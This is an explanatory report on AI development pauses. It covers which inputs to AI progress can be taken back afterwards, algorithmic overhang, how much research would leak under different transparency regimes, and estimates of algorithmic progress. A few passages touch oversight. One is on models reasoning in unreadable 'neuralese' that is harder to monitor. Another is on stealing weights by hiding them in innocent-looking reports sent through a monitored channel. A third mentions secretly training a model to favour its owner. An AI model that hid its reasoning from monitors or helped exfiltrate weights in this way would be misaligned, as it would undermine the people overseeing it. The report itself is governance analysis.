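# Which AI inputs can be reversed after a development pause, and how algorithmic overhang affects pause policy

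## What a development pause stops and what keeps growing

A development pause is a rule or agreement that temporarily halts or caps the advance of the most capable AI systems. Existing systems may stay in use. Luisa Rodriguez (2026) pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, their customers would still have ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who favour a pause mostly want time to learn how to control more capable systems and time for governments to prepare.

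AI progress has several causes, and most proposals for a pause act on only one or two of them. While a company waits to train its next model, factories keep shipping chips and researchers keep finding better training methods. When the pause ends, the company may have more chips and better methods than when it began, and may be able to make up the lost progress quickly. How much that matters depends partly on which inputs grew, because inspectors can count chips and a government can switch them off or destroy them, but nobody can withdraw a method once it is public.

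### The inputs to AI progress

The first input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train flagship models, answer customers (inference) and test new methods (experiment compute). The second input is algorithms, which include model designs, training recipes and ways of preparing data. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in these that yields the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute.

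Data is the text, code and images a model learns from, now including material that other AI models generate. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the finished model. The last input is skilled people, who decide which experiments are worth running and remember what failed.

Growth in one of these inputs drives growth in others. *Cruxes for overhang*, a September 2023 post by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lists some of these feedback loops: AI tools speed up research, revenue pays for more spending, the promise of better models draws investors and staff, and users generate data. The first loop has since become the important one. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because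 it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

How much AI speeds up AI development is less certain. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, called the evidence unclear in August 2026. By November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Either way, model weights now provide some research labour, so a pause that lets research departments keep using today's best models keeps that labour available.

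Researchers combine the first two inputs into one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

In an invented example, a company enters a two-year pause with 100,000 chips and methods whose efficiency is set at 1. During the pause it doubles its chips to 200,000, and its researchers find methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result, which raises efficiency to 3. Effective compute (chips times efficiency) grows sixfold, from 100,000 to 600,000. It would still have tripled if the pause had frozen only the chip count, and doubled if the pause had frozen only the methods.

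So a limit on chips slows the growth of AI capability but doesn't stop it. Rodriguez compares such a limit to rationing a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Her example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in early 2025 released a model that rivaled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of the computing power.

The multiplication is a simplification. AI Impacts noted that some better methods work, or are worthwhile, only at large scale. A method that tripled efficiency in small experiments may therefore give a larger or smaller gain in a very large run.

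### Four kinds of pause

Proposals differ in how long the pause lasts, what triggers it and who enforces it. To see what builds up during a pause, it is more useful to sort them by which activities they allow to continue.

The most familiar kind of pause halts the largest training runs. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an October 2023 review of a debate about pausing AI, found some agreement on how this would work. Governments would ban models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, for example more than GPT-4 used, and would monitor high-performance chips to enforce the ban. Chip makers would keep selling chips, companies would keep serving customers, and researchers would keep testing ideas on models below the limit. The review estimated that such a pause might slow algorithmic progress very slightly, because researchers would have fewer big models to experiment on, and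 would not slow hardware progress at all. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that when Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model in November 2026, smaller-scale research continued inside the company and was going to offset part of the delay.

One worry about this kind of halt is that companies would shift the freed effort to algorithms and find better ones sooner. AI Impacts thought this unlikely, because people who scale up training runs can't easily switch to inventing algorithms, and companies already had strong reason to look for any improvements they could find with a little more effort.

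A cap on research compute also limits small experiments. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that each company spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Researchers could still read, argue and write code, but they could test fewer ideas. Chips would keep accumulating, and because the cap is a percentage, a company that doubled its total compute could also double its compute for improving capabilities. An outside firm could also help a company get around the cap by paying to use its model as a customer, generating training data with it and sending the data back. The proposal would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

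A research ban restricts an activity rather than a quantity. In 2026 that activity is usually AI research by AI systems. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, to do or assist AI research. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a much broader ban in an open letter in October 2025. It wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported.

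Bans of this sort don't stop chip production or any research outside the definition. They also need someone to apply the definition. Under the nine-month rule, auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project expects this to be feasible after some trial and error, but that is a guess because no regulator has tried it.

A general halt stops frontier training and the experiments that lead up to it. The simplest version in the AI Futures Project's list requires companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Even then, people would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models, and companies might stockpile data for later use. The chips would also remain. The group thinks that an international halt without preparation might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a while,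 but those chips could be switched back on later.

A ban only on *releasing* new models belongs in none of these groups. It lets companies keep training models internally, which is largely how they learn to build stronger ones.

Other writers sort pauses by timing. Astral Codex Ten separates a "surgical" pause, which starts just before dangerous AI appears, from a "regulatory" pause, which lasts until a competent agency exists. A longer pause gives chips and methods more time to accumulate, but which of them accumulate depends on what the pause stops. A surgical pause could halt only large training runs or halt development generally, and different inputs would keep growing in each case.

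### What "overhang" means

Overhang is capability that developers could gain quickly once a restriction ends, because inputs built up while it was in force. Compute overhang comes from accumulated chips, and algorithmic overhang comes from methods that researchers have discovered but not yet used at full scale. The company in the example above gains a factor of two from chips and a factor of three from methods during its pause. If both carry over to a large run, it can train with six times the effective compute it had before.

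The term "overhang" is older than the debate about pauses, and it used to mean something else. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They imagined that computers would keep getting cheaper while the software for human-level AI proved very hard to write, so that when someone finally wrote it, there would already be enough cheap hardware to run a great many copies. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term "hardware overhang" in discussing how fast AI would move past the human level after reaching it. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) kept that sense and added the contrasting case, in which the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, and the first powerful AI systems are costly and rare. *Computing Overhang*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, emphasizes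 new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently, which is close to what algorithmic overhang means now.

In all of these cases developers lack an idea, whereas in a pause they lack permission. The newer use of the term spread in 2023, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Astral Codex Ten set out the objection that hardware would improve throughout the six months, every company would rush to use it at the end, and one large jump would replace a series of small steps that engineers could have tested and debugged.

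By then the term had so many meanings that one online post, *Taboo “compute overhang”*, advised people to avoid it or define it every time. When asked what it meant, the writer's friends most often said that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post argued that this definition was useless, because human-level AI would need very little hardware with good enough methods, so a claim about hardware is meaningless unless it specifies the methods.

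*Cruxes for overhang* defines the size of an overhang as how much more capable the leading companies could rapidly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, mainly by using more training compute. AI Impacts proposed measuring it in orders of magnitude of that compute. If a rule caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations, and companies could make good use of 10²⁸ on the day it lapses, the overhang is two orders of magnitude. This figure counts only physical compute, whereas a measure of effective compute would also account for improvements in methods.

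An overhang leads to a jump in capability only if developers can catch up and either the pause ends suddenly or someone evades it. AI Impacts describes two simple models of catching up. Here, f(t) is the capability developers would have reached at time t without a pause, and T is the length of the pause in years. If progress resumes at its old rate, capability after the pause is f(t − T), so developers stay T years behind and no jump occurs. If they catch up fully, capability returns to f(t) soon after the restart, and T years of progress arrive almost at once.

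AI Impacts thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not claim to know where. It doubted full catch-up, because a company that skips the intermediate training runs also misses the experience, revenue and better research tools those runs would have brought. It also rejected the claim that any slowing of AI creates an overhang. A policy that makes chips more expensive or slows the spread of ideas does not build up unused inputs for later.

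### Why the question is live in late 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 of them had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that they did not ask for a pause itself. The AI Futures Project had published Plan A, its scheme for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, earlier in July, and it responded to the statement within about a week with its domestic proposals. It warned that an international agreement could leave a great deal of compute unused for capabilities work, and called this "dry tinder"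 for very fast progress if the agreement dissolved. In September Amodei called for slowing down, but not for halting training. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on making models safe.

The proposals have since moved closer to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve AI. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to train its successors. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to the same report, Democratic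 victories in the midterm elections had made a safety law more likely. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which relayed a report by Axios. None of these plans would stop every input, and a waiting period for new models would not by itself limit the supply of chips.

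### The decisions in order

Anyone designing or evaluating a pause has to settle the following questions. Their order matters because each answer narrows the later ones. For instance, a designer who concludes that nobody can take methods back has a stronger reason to ask whether research should continue at all. Most of the relevant numbers come from scenarios and from models built on judgement.

1. Which inputs can someone remove or withhold after they have grown, and which are there for good?
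2. How much will methods improve while the pause lasts?
3. Does the build-up make the restart more dangerous than steady progress would have been?
4. How should companies divide their compute between safety research and capabilities research in the meantime?
5. Should chips be free to advance, or methods, or both, or neither?
6. If chips may advance, how can the parties make sure that they can remove the new ones should the agreement fail?
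7. What allowance should the plan make for rivals who never joined, and for covert projects by those who did?
8. How can the parties lift the pause without releasing everything that built up at once?

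## Which inputs can be taken back after they have grown

An input is reversible if someone can afterwards remove whatever growth took place during a pause, or can withhold it from the people who would use it. To find out whether that is possible for a particular input, the designer of a pause can ask five questions:

1. Can inspectors count it?
2. Can they find out where it is?
3. Can its owner or a government withhold it from people who want to use it?
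4. Can anyone destroy it?
5. How quickly could developers rebuild it?

The first two questions matter because nobody can withhold or destroy something they can't find. Once an input has been found, either withholding or destroying it is enough. The answer to the last question determines how long the reversal lasts. For example, if a government destroys something that developers can replace in three months, the reversal lasts three months.

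Inspectors will always miss something, and this does more damage when they are looking for information than when they are looking for objects. A government can tolerate some failures in controlling chips, because a developer who hides 2% of the world's chips has only 2% of its computing power. But a developer who hides one copy of a model's weights has the whole model and can make unlimited copies, so a single leaked file may be enough to lose control of the model permanently.

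Here is how nine inputs fare. The ratings are judgements, and the rebuilding times assume that developers have the money and permission to rebuild.

| Input | Count and locate? | Withhold? | Destroy? | Time to rebuild | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large stocks yes, small or smuggled ones often not | Yes | Yes | About 7 to 18 months at recent factory output | Mostly reversible, if someone also controls the factories |
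| Chip factories | Yes | Yes, by halting production or supplies | Yes | Years | Reversible |
| Data centres | Large ones yes | Yes, by cutting power or access | Yes | Months to years | Reversible |
| Secured weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, by deleting them | Months, by retraining | Reversible until someone steals a copy |
| Released weights | No | No | No | Minutes, by copying | Irreversible |
| Training data | Private collections only | Private collections only | Private collections only | Varies widely | Partly reversible |
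| Published methods | No | No | No | No rebuilding needed | Irreversible |
| Secret methods | Files yes, memories no | For a time | Files yes, memories no | Short, while staff remember | Mostly irreversible |
| Staff | Mostly | Partly, by barring them from the work | No | Years, by training new people | Know-how fades slowly |

### Why governments can take compute back

Chips can be taken back mainly because they are physical objects that few companies can make. TSMC of Taiwan alone manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, adds in an essay on restraining AI capabilities that chip makers also depend on equipment from ASML, and that chipmaking equipment is extremely expensive and specialised. A government that wanted to stop the production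 of new chips would therefore have only a few factories and suppliers to watch.

Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of it runs in large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide.

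This makes it possible to trace chips through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips using the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would then move those chips to licensed data centres, and each country's auditors would inspect the other's data centres. The monitoring technology is still one to two years from being finished, according to the same article.

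Governments can take chips out of use without destroying them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop developers from training models with more than a certain amount of compute. A global registry would record where chips go after they leave the factory, and sellers would have to check who their buyers are, which they could do with methods that banks already use. Some chips would need a licence to keep running, or would have built-in limits on how much computation they could perform or how many other chips they could connect to. Production quotas would limit how many chips are made. The authors concede that some of these mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require changes to the hardware.

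### Where control of compute fails

Smugglers have already gotten chips past government controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips had reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025. The first method totals the chips that indictments and news reports describe as having left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. It gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents (a unit based on the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip). The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each one sold, and gives a median of about 700,000.

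Epoch AI combined the two and got a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute and about 3% of the world's. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allowed for a detection rate from 10% to 80%, and said it couldn't confidently choose between those values based on the evidence.

A treaty might miss a smaller share of chips than the 3% or more that the smuggling estimate suggests, which is at least twice the 1.5% that the AI Futures Project expects to lose track of. The smugglers were evading the American government, and selling the banned chips inside China isn't illegal. Under a joint agreement China would be counting chips too, and many of the smuggled ones might turn up in ordinary Chinese data centres. The estimate does show that sellers' records aren't enough on their own. One company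 in the study, a Singaporean cloud provider called Megaspeed, appears to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported from Nvidia.

If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's stock, the whole stock was about 22 million, and 1.5% of that is 330,000. That is small compared with what the leading companies have, but if methods became three times as efficient during a pause, those hidden chips would do as much as about a million chips using the old methods.

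The other weakness is that factories can replace the chips that governments destroy. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, and companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024. If few old chips were retired, about two-thirds of the year-end stock was less than a year old.

If a government had destroyed all existing AI compute on the last day of 2025 but left the chip factories alone, the world would have had the same amount again after eighteen months at the 2025 rate of production. If production had grown by another factor of 2.7, it would have taken about seven months. These estimates are rough and assume that buildings and power were available for the new chips, but they show why destroying chips does little unless someone also limits production. Plan A, which would let each side disable or destroy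 the other's new data centres, faces the same problem.

The owner of a stopped factory can easily restart it. Destroying a factory has a longer effect, because a replacement needs specialised machines that only a few suppliers make. So a government that can't count on controlling production for long has a reason to limit how many factories companies build during the pause.

### Weights and data

Secured model weights are a little like chips in that a company can know where every copy is and delete them all. It can retrain the model afterward if it still has the chips, the data and the training recipe. But once the weights are published or stolen, the company can't take back the copies that outsiders hold.

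The main protection is to control how information leaves the data centre. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, describes separate data centres for research and for serving customers. In the research centres, no human inside or outside the company could look directly at the weights. Outgoing information would pass through a channel limited to about one megabyte per second, and every byte would be copied to a public database. Researchers and the public would bid for a share of the channel's capacity.

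The speed limit alone wouldn't stop a thief. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which a thief using the whole channel could send out in about twelve days. But the thief would have to outbid everyone else for those twelve days, and would leave a public copy of whatever went out. Someone could still hide pieces of the weights inside innocent-looking reports, which the supplement raises as a problem for its more secretive options. The much faster connection that carries the weights from the research centres to the centres that serve customers also needs its own protection.

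Data is harder to take back than weights but easier than methods. Nobody can take public web text out of circulation. A private collection of training exercises, however, may be so large that a company can guard it much as it guards weights. Employees can memorise the idea for such a dataset but not its contents, and a rival who knows the idea still has to spend compute and money to recreate the dataset.

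### Why nobody can take a published method back

A training method may fit in a short paper or a few lines of code. Copying it is free and doesn't deprive anyone else of it. In 2017 researchers at Google published a model design called the transformer. OpenAI and Anthropic later built their products on it, and Google could not now take it away from them.

Training methods are also hard to detect in use. A developer can run a better training recipe on the same chips in the same building, using the same amount of electricity. Inspectors who can read the code on a declared cluster might notice the change, but a satellite or a power meter would not show it. Carlsmith writes that the United States might become confident that China isn't building new data centres, but that it would be much harder to rule out a secret state-backed effort to improve algorithms with whatever compute had escaped monitoring.

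He thinks that being highly confident that people are obeying a ban on research would require monitoring what researchers read, discuss and try out, which is much scarier than any surveillance compute controls need. He is more hopeful about a government enforcing such a ban on its own territory, since governments already outlaw some research on chemical and biological weapons, and fear of punishment deters most people. But such a law only slows the discovery and spread of new methods, and people would still know the existing ones.

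Secrecy has a similar limit. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* points out that methods are often short enough to memorise. Researchers will remember them after leaving a secure site, even if the company deletes its files.

The company in the earlier example increased its effective compute sixfold during its pause, twofold from chips and threefold from methods. If the government removes all the new chips, the company still has three times the effective compute it had when the pause began, and nobody has a way to remove the gain from methods.

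### Know-how that fades without practice

Knowledge may be less permanent than this suggests. In a sociology of science paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that much of what weapons designers know is tacit, meaning that it resides in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. They argued that if designers stopped designing and no new generation learned from them, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the technology rather than simply copy it.

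Their evidence was the history of the weapons and the memories of the people who made them. In a summary for The Independent, they wrote that the physicists of the Manhattan Project had expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. The future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually employed several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

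The United States' experience since it stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 gives some idea of how know-how decays. Gusterson (2005) described weapons scientists trying to train their successors through simulations, so that people who had never tested a weapon could look after old ones. They had to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been left in filing cabinets, and even replacing one glue with another made design teams worry whether a weapon would still work. The knowledge had become harder to use, but the laboratories were still working to preserve it more than ten years after the last test.

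Some AI knowledge is probably tacit too. People who have run very large training runs know what tends to go wrong, and they may never have written down much of what they learned from failed experiments. If a pause scattered these teams, a company restarting its work would lose time relearning what they knew, and a covert project that had never employed them would be at a greater disadvantage.

But the comparison with nuclear weapons overstates how much know-how would fade. Uninvention takes about as long as a generation of designers takes to retire, while most proposed pauses last for months or years. Carlsmith thinks international restraint might hold for at least a few years but doubts that it could last for decades. Most kinds of pause also let researchers keep practising on smaller models. And AI methods are largely software. Someone who gets a working training program can run it and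 check the result, while someone who gets a bomb design still has to make the parts and can't easily test the bomb.

Another difference is that a model that can help with AI research has absorbed some of its developers' written knowledge, and its weights will still contain that knowledge after the developers leave. How much of their tacit knowledge it has absorbed is unknown. A pause meant to make know-how decay would therefore have to be long and general, and would also have to stop people from using existing models for AI research. Even then, it would be unwise to count on much decay in the first few years.

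### Methods that need large amounts of compute

Knowledge of a method is also of limited use without the equipment. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists some of the things a country needs to build nuclear weapons, including knowledge of the theory, fissile material, processing plants, money, a place to test and institutions that can manage a big construction project.

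Compute plays a similar part in AI. A small group could not use a published method that works only in very large runs, and on some estimates most algorithmic progress has depended on scale. Carlsmith says that algorithmic research is also quite a bit easier to restrict because researchers need compute for experiments. As long as governments control the chips, they can withhold much of the benefit of a method even after it has been published.

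Plan A proposes that, where possible, regulators push research towards methods that don't spread easily. These include methods that need enormous scale, huge libraries of training exercises or software built around particular hardware. Regulators would favour them over methods that spread easily, such as new model designs.

This kind of reversal depends on control over chips and lasts only as long as that control does. A company that gets its large clusters back after a pause can use every scale-dependent method that researchers published in the meantime. The reversal also fails if researchers find a method that needs little compute. Some critics of Plan A expect this, and think that researchers working with small models may find an algorithm so efficient that thousands of groups around the world could use it to build superhuman AI. If they are right, controlling data centres will not be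 enough. Others think this unlikely, because so much past progress needed large computers. This is perhaps the deepest disagreement about whether compute controls can support a long pause.

In the less extreme case, methods improve gradually and each chip becomes a little more dangerous. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore propose that an expert panel lower the compute threshold from time to time, using tests of model capabilities to decide by how much. The threshold would fall when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. They note that the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without a full vote in Parliament. Lowering the threshold keeps the rule from becoming outdated, but governments must then find and watch smaller and smaller clusters.

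### How much would leak

If companies keep doing research during a slowdown, governments have to decide who gets to see it. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* sets out three levels of openness for research that continues. (It also includes the option of banning compute-intensive research altogether, in which case there would be few new methods to protect.)

Under total research transparency, almost all code, methods and records of experiments become public immediately. Weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information stay inside the data centres. Anyone could buy compute there and study the newest models with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

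Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a secure site with auditors from both countries. The auditors write reports on what happens there, and both countries agree on what to remove before anyone outside reads the reports. The researchers can go home, and they are the main way methods would leak.

Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors would live on the site and could not leave or communicate with the outside, except perhaps by sending a minimal signal at intervals. Finished models would still go to the centres that serve customers. The public and most of the government would know almost nothing about what was happening inside, so they would have to trust the auditors.

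One of Plan A's authors has estimated how much of total AI progress would reach covert projects in usable form at each level. The calculation assumes that half of all progress comes from methods and data and the other half from training compute. The first half leaks when methods and data leak. The second half leaks when someone steals weights, because a thief with the weights has the result of a training run without having to pay for it. So:

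total leaked = 0.5 × share of methods and data leaked + 0.5 × share of weights leaked

| Level of openness | Methods and data leaked | Weights leaked | Calculation | Total leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 33.5 + 5 | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 23.5 + 0.5 | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7 + 0.05 | 7% |

The first column of the author's table has the wrong heading. The heading describes 67, 47 and 14% as the shares of methods and data defended, but the totals are correct only if these are the shares leaked. Under the printed heading, total transparency would leak about 22% of progress and complete isolation about 43%, which makes no sense. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives the same three figures and labels them as leaked.

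When companies publish nearly all their research, only 67% of this progress leaks, because the rest is largely improvements to big datasets, which remain under guard. A sealed site still leaks 14%. The plan describes these figures as very rough, says its writers are not security experts, and invites experts to make better forecasts.

These estimates also depend heavily on the assumed equal split between methods and compute. If 80% of progress came from training compute, the same formula would give a total leak of about 21% under full publication and 3% under isolation. If 80% came from methods and data, full publication would leak about 56%. So the leak from publishing depends partly on what kind of progress the agreement allows.

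### The case for publishing anyway

Plan A recommends total research transparency, even though it predicts that methods will leak to covert projects, because it treats bad regulation as the greater concern. The person who estimated the leaks also guesses that outsiders would have about 90% of the information relevant to safety decisions (weighted by importance) under full publication, 40% under filtered transparency and none under isolation. By these estimates, moving from filtered transparency to full publication would let another 14% of progress leak and more than double what outsiders know about whether the systems are safe.

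The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, describes evaluating AI companies without that information. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was closely connected to that risk. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss all of them. When the group could finally talk to more people, those people raised many considerations it had missed. A friend of the author compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

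Publication would also make rules simpler to write and enforce. A regulator wouldn't have to foresee every loophole, because rival companies and independent researchers could read the code and object when a developer broke the spirit of a rule. They could also check whether a company had secretly trained its model to favour the company or a government.

Openness might also slow research by making discoveries less profitable. Today's models mostly reason in readable text, which people can check for signs of trouble. A model that reasoned in unreadable internal signals, sometimes called neuralese, might be more capable but harder to monitor. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* argues that each company now has a reason to research such models, because it fears a competitor will do so first. If everyone had to publish, competitors could copy the result at once, and the company would have given up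 a safety advantage for very little gain.

This argument is weaker than the one about scrutiny. Free publication has been one of the main causes of rapid progress in AI because it lets thousands of people build on each discovery, as they did with the transformer. Forced publication would reduce the reward for finding a method but increase the number of people who could improve on it, and nobody has measured which effect would be larger. Companies might also do less safety research if competitors could use it for free, so Plan A suggests subsidies. Some companies might avoid experiments that could make their models look bad in public.

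*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) recounts a similar dispute in computer security, where researchers defended openness against considerable pressure from industry and, over decades, developed norms for limiting its side effects. The analogy is useful for evidence about risks, such as a flaw in a company's safety tests, but less useful for training methods. A software maker can usually fix a published flaw, but no later update stops people from using a better way to train AI.

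Some critics therefore want governments to restrict the spread of advanced AI research, as the United States does with nuclear weapons design and some military uses of radar. This would probably slow progress, as they intend. But if American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories to enforce the rules, both governments would learn about any very efficient algorithm found there. Either could then use it in secret, and the public would know less about the danger.

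Companies and governments have their own reasons to resist publication, which would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and a large part of the United States' lead over China. Planned Obsolescence expects that the world will most likely have to settle for a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors. Methods would leak under either arrangement, so the main safeguard in the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* is to limit how many new methods researchers develop.

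## Estimating how much algorithmic progress builds up during a pause

Nobody can take back algorithmic methods, so anyone designing a pause needs to estimate how much those methods will improve during it. No one has paused AI development for long enough to measure this. Researchers have estimated how fast methods improved while compute was growing quickly, and they have some evidence about how much slower methods would improve if compute stopped growing.

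Estimates of algorithmic progress measure how much less training compute is needed to match an earlier model, so threefold progress in a year means matching last year's model with a third of the compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published estimates for language models range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars.

### How researchers measure it

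The best-known figure is about three times a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed test results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts how badly a model will do at guessing the next word. It uses the size of the model (N) and the amount of text the model learned from (D):

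error = P / N^α + Q / D^β

They estimated the constants P, Q, α and β from the data. They multiplied N and D by factors that grow every year, which in effect treats a 2020 model as a larger 2015 model trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the combined growth of the two factors gives the yearly saving in compute. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

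This estimate is now mostly of historical interest. It stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, which teaches models to follow instructions and to reason at length. It also assumes that every company's methods were equally good at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

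Ho later returned to the question with a different team and a broader measure of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. They then related a model's capability on that scale, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods. To separate the two, the team studied three Meta model families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1). Within each family, Meta used the same recipe at several sizes, so any difference in capability should come from compute. The team used the average k, 0.168, to calculate b for the most capable models of each period, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about six, which means the compute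 needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

The range around that figure is wide, from 1 to 50 times, mainly because k depends on just twelve models. The Llama 2 family implies fourfold progress a year, and the Llama 3.1 family implies twentyfold. If compute helps less than the average suggests, methods must have contributed more.

On the same scale, the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have produced about 0.3 units of that with training compute held fixed. If methods kept improving at the same rate, freezing training compute would cut the pace of progress by a little less than half. It is harder to determine whether methods would keep improving at that rate during a freeze.

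Two other estimates include post-training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates progress at a factor of about 3.5 a year. It uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that AI agents can complete at a given success rate. The Epoch AI researcher who reviewed the published estimates, and had contributed to some of them, gave a personal best guess of a factor of 10 a year, but said this might change from day to day.

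### Cheaper access and progress at the frontier

The highest of the well-known estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Unlike the other estimates, it measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the author tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach that score and measured how fast this minimum fell. The median was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

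Catching up is easier than leading because followers know that a result is possible and may know how to achieve it. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI describes an early example in which DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train.

The individual rates behind the MIRI estimate vary widely, from about 2 times a year at one score to about 30,000 at another, and some of the trend lines are based on two or three models. In the comments on the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader blamed two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The reader withdrew the claim after the author removed both models and found that the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44.

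Other objections from the same reader still hold. Developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and newer models do more computation when they answer, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. Even so, the reader accepted that catch-up progress is much faster than threefold a year. Ho's 2025 team tried a similar method in an appendix and got a median of about 10, with a range from 2 to 400, but considered it unreliable.

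| Estimate | What it covers | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | About 3× | 1.8 to 5.3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of task that agents can complete | About 3.5× | 2 to 37× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models, on many benchmarks | About 6× | 1 to 50× |
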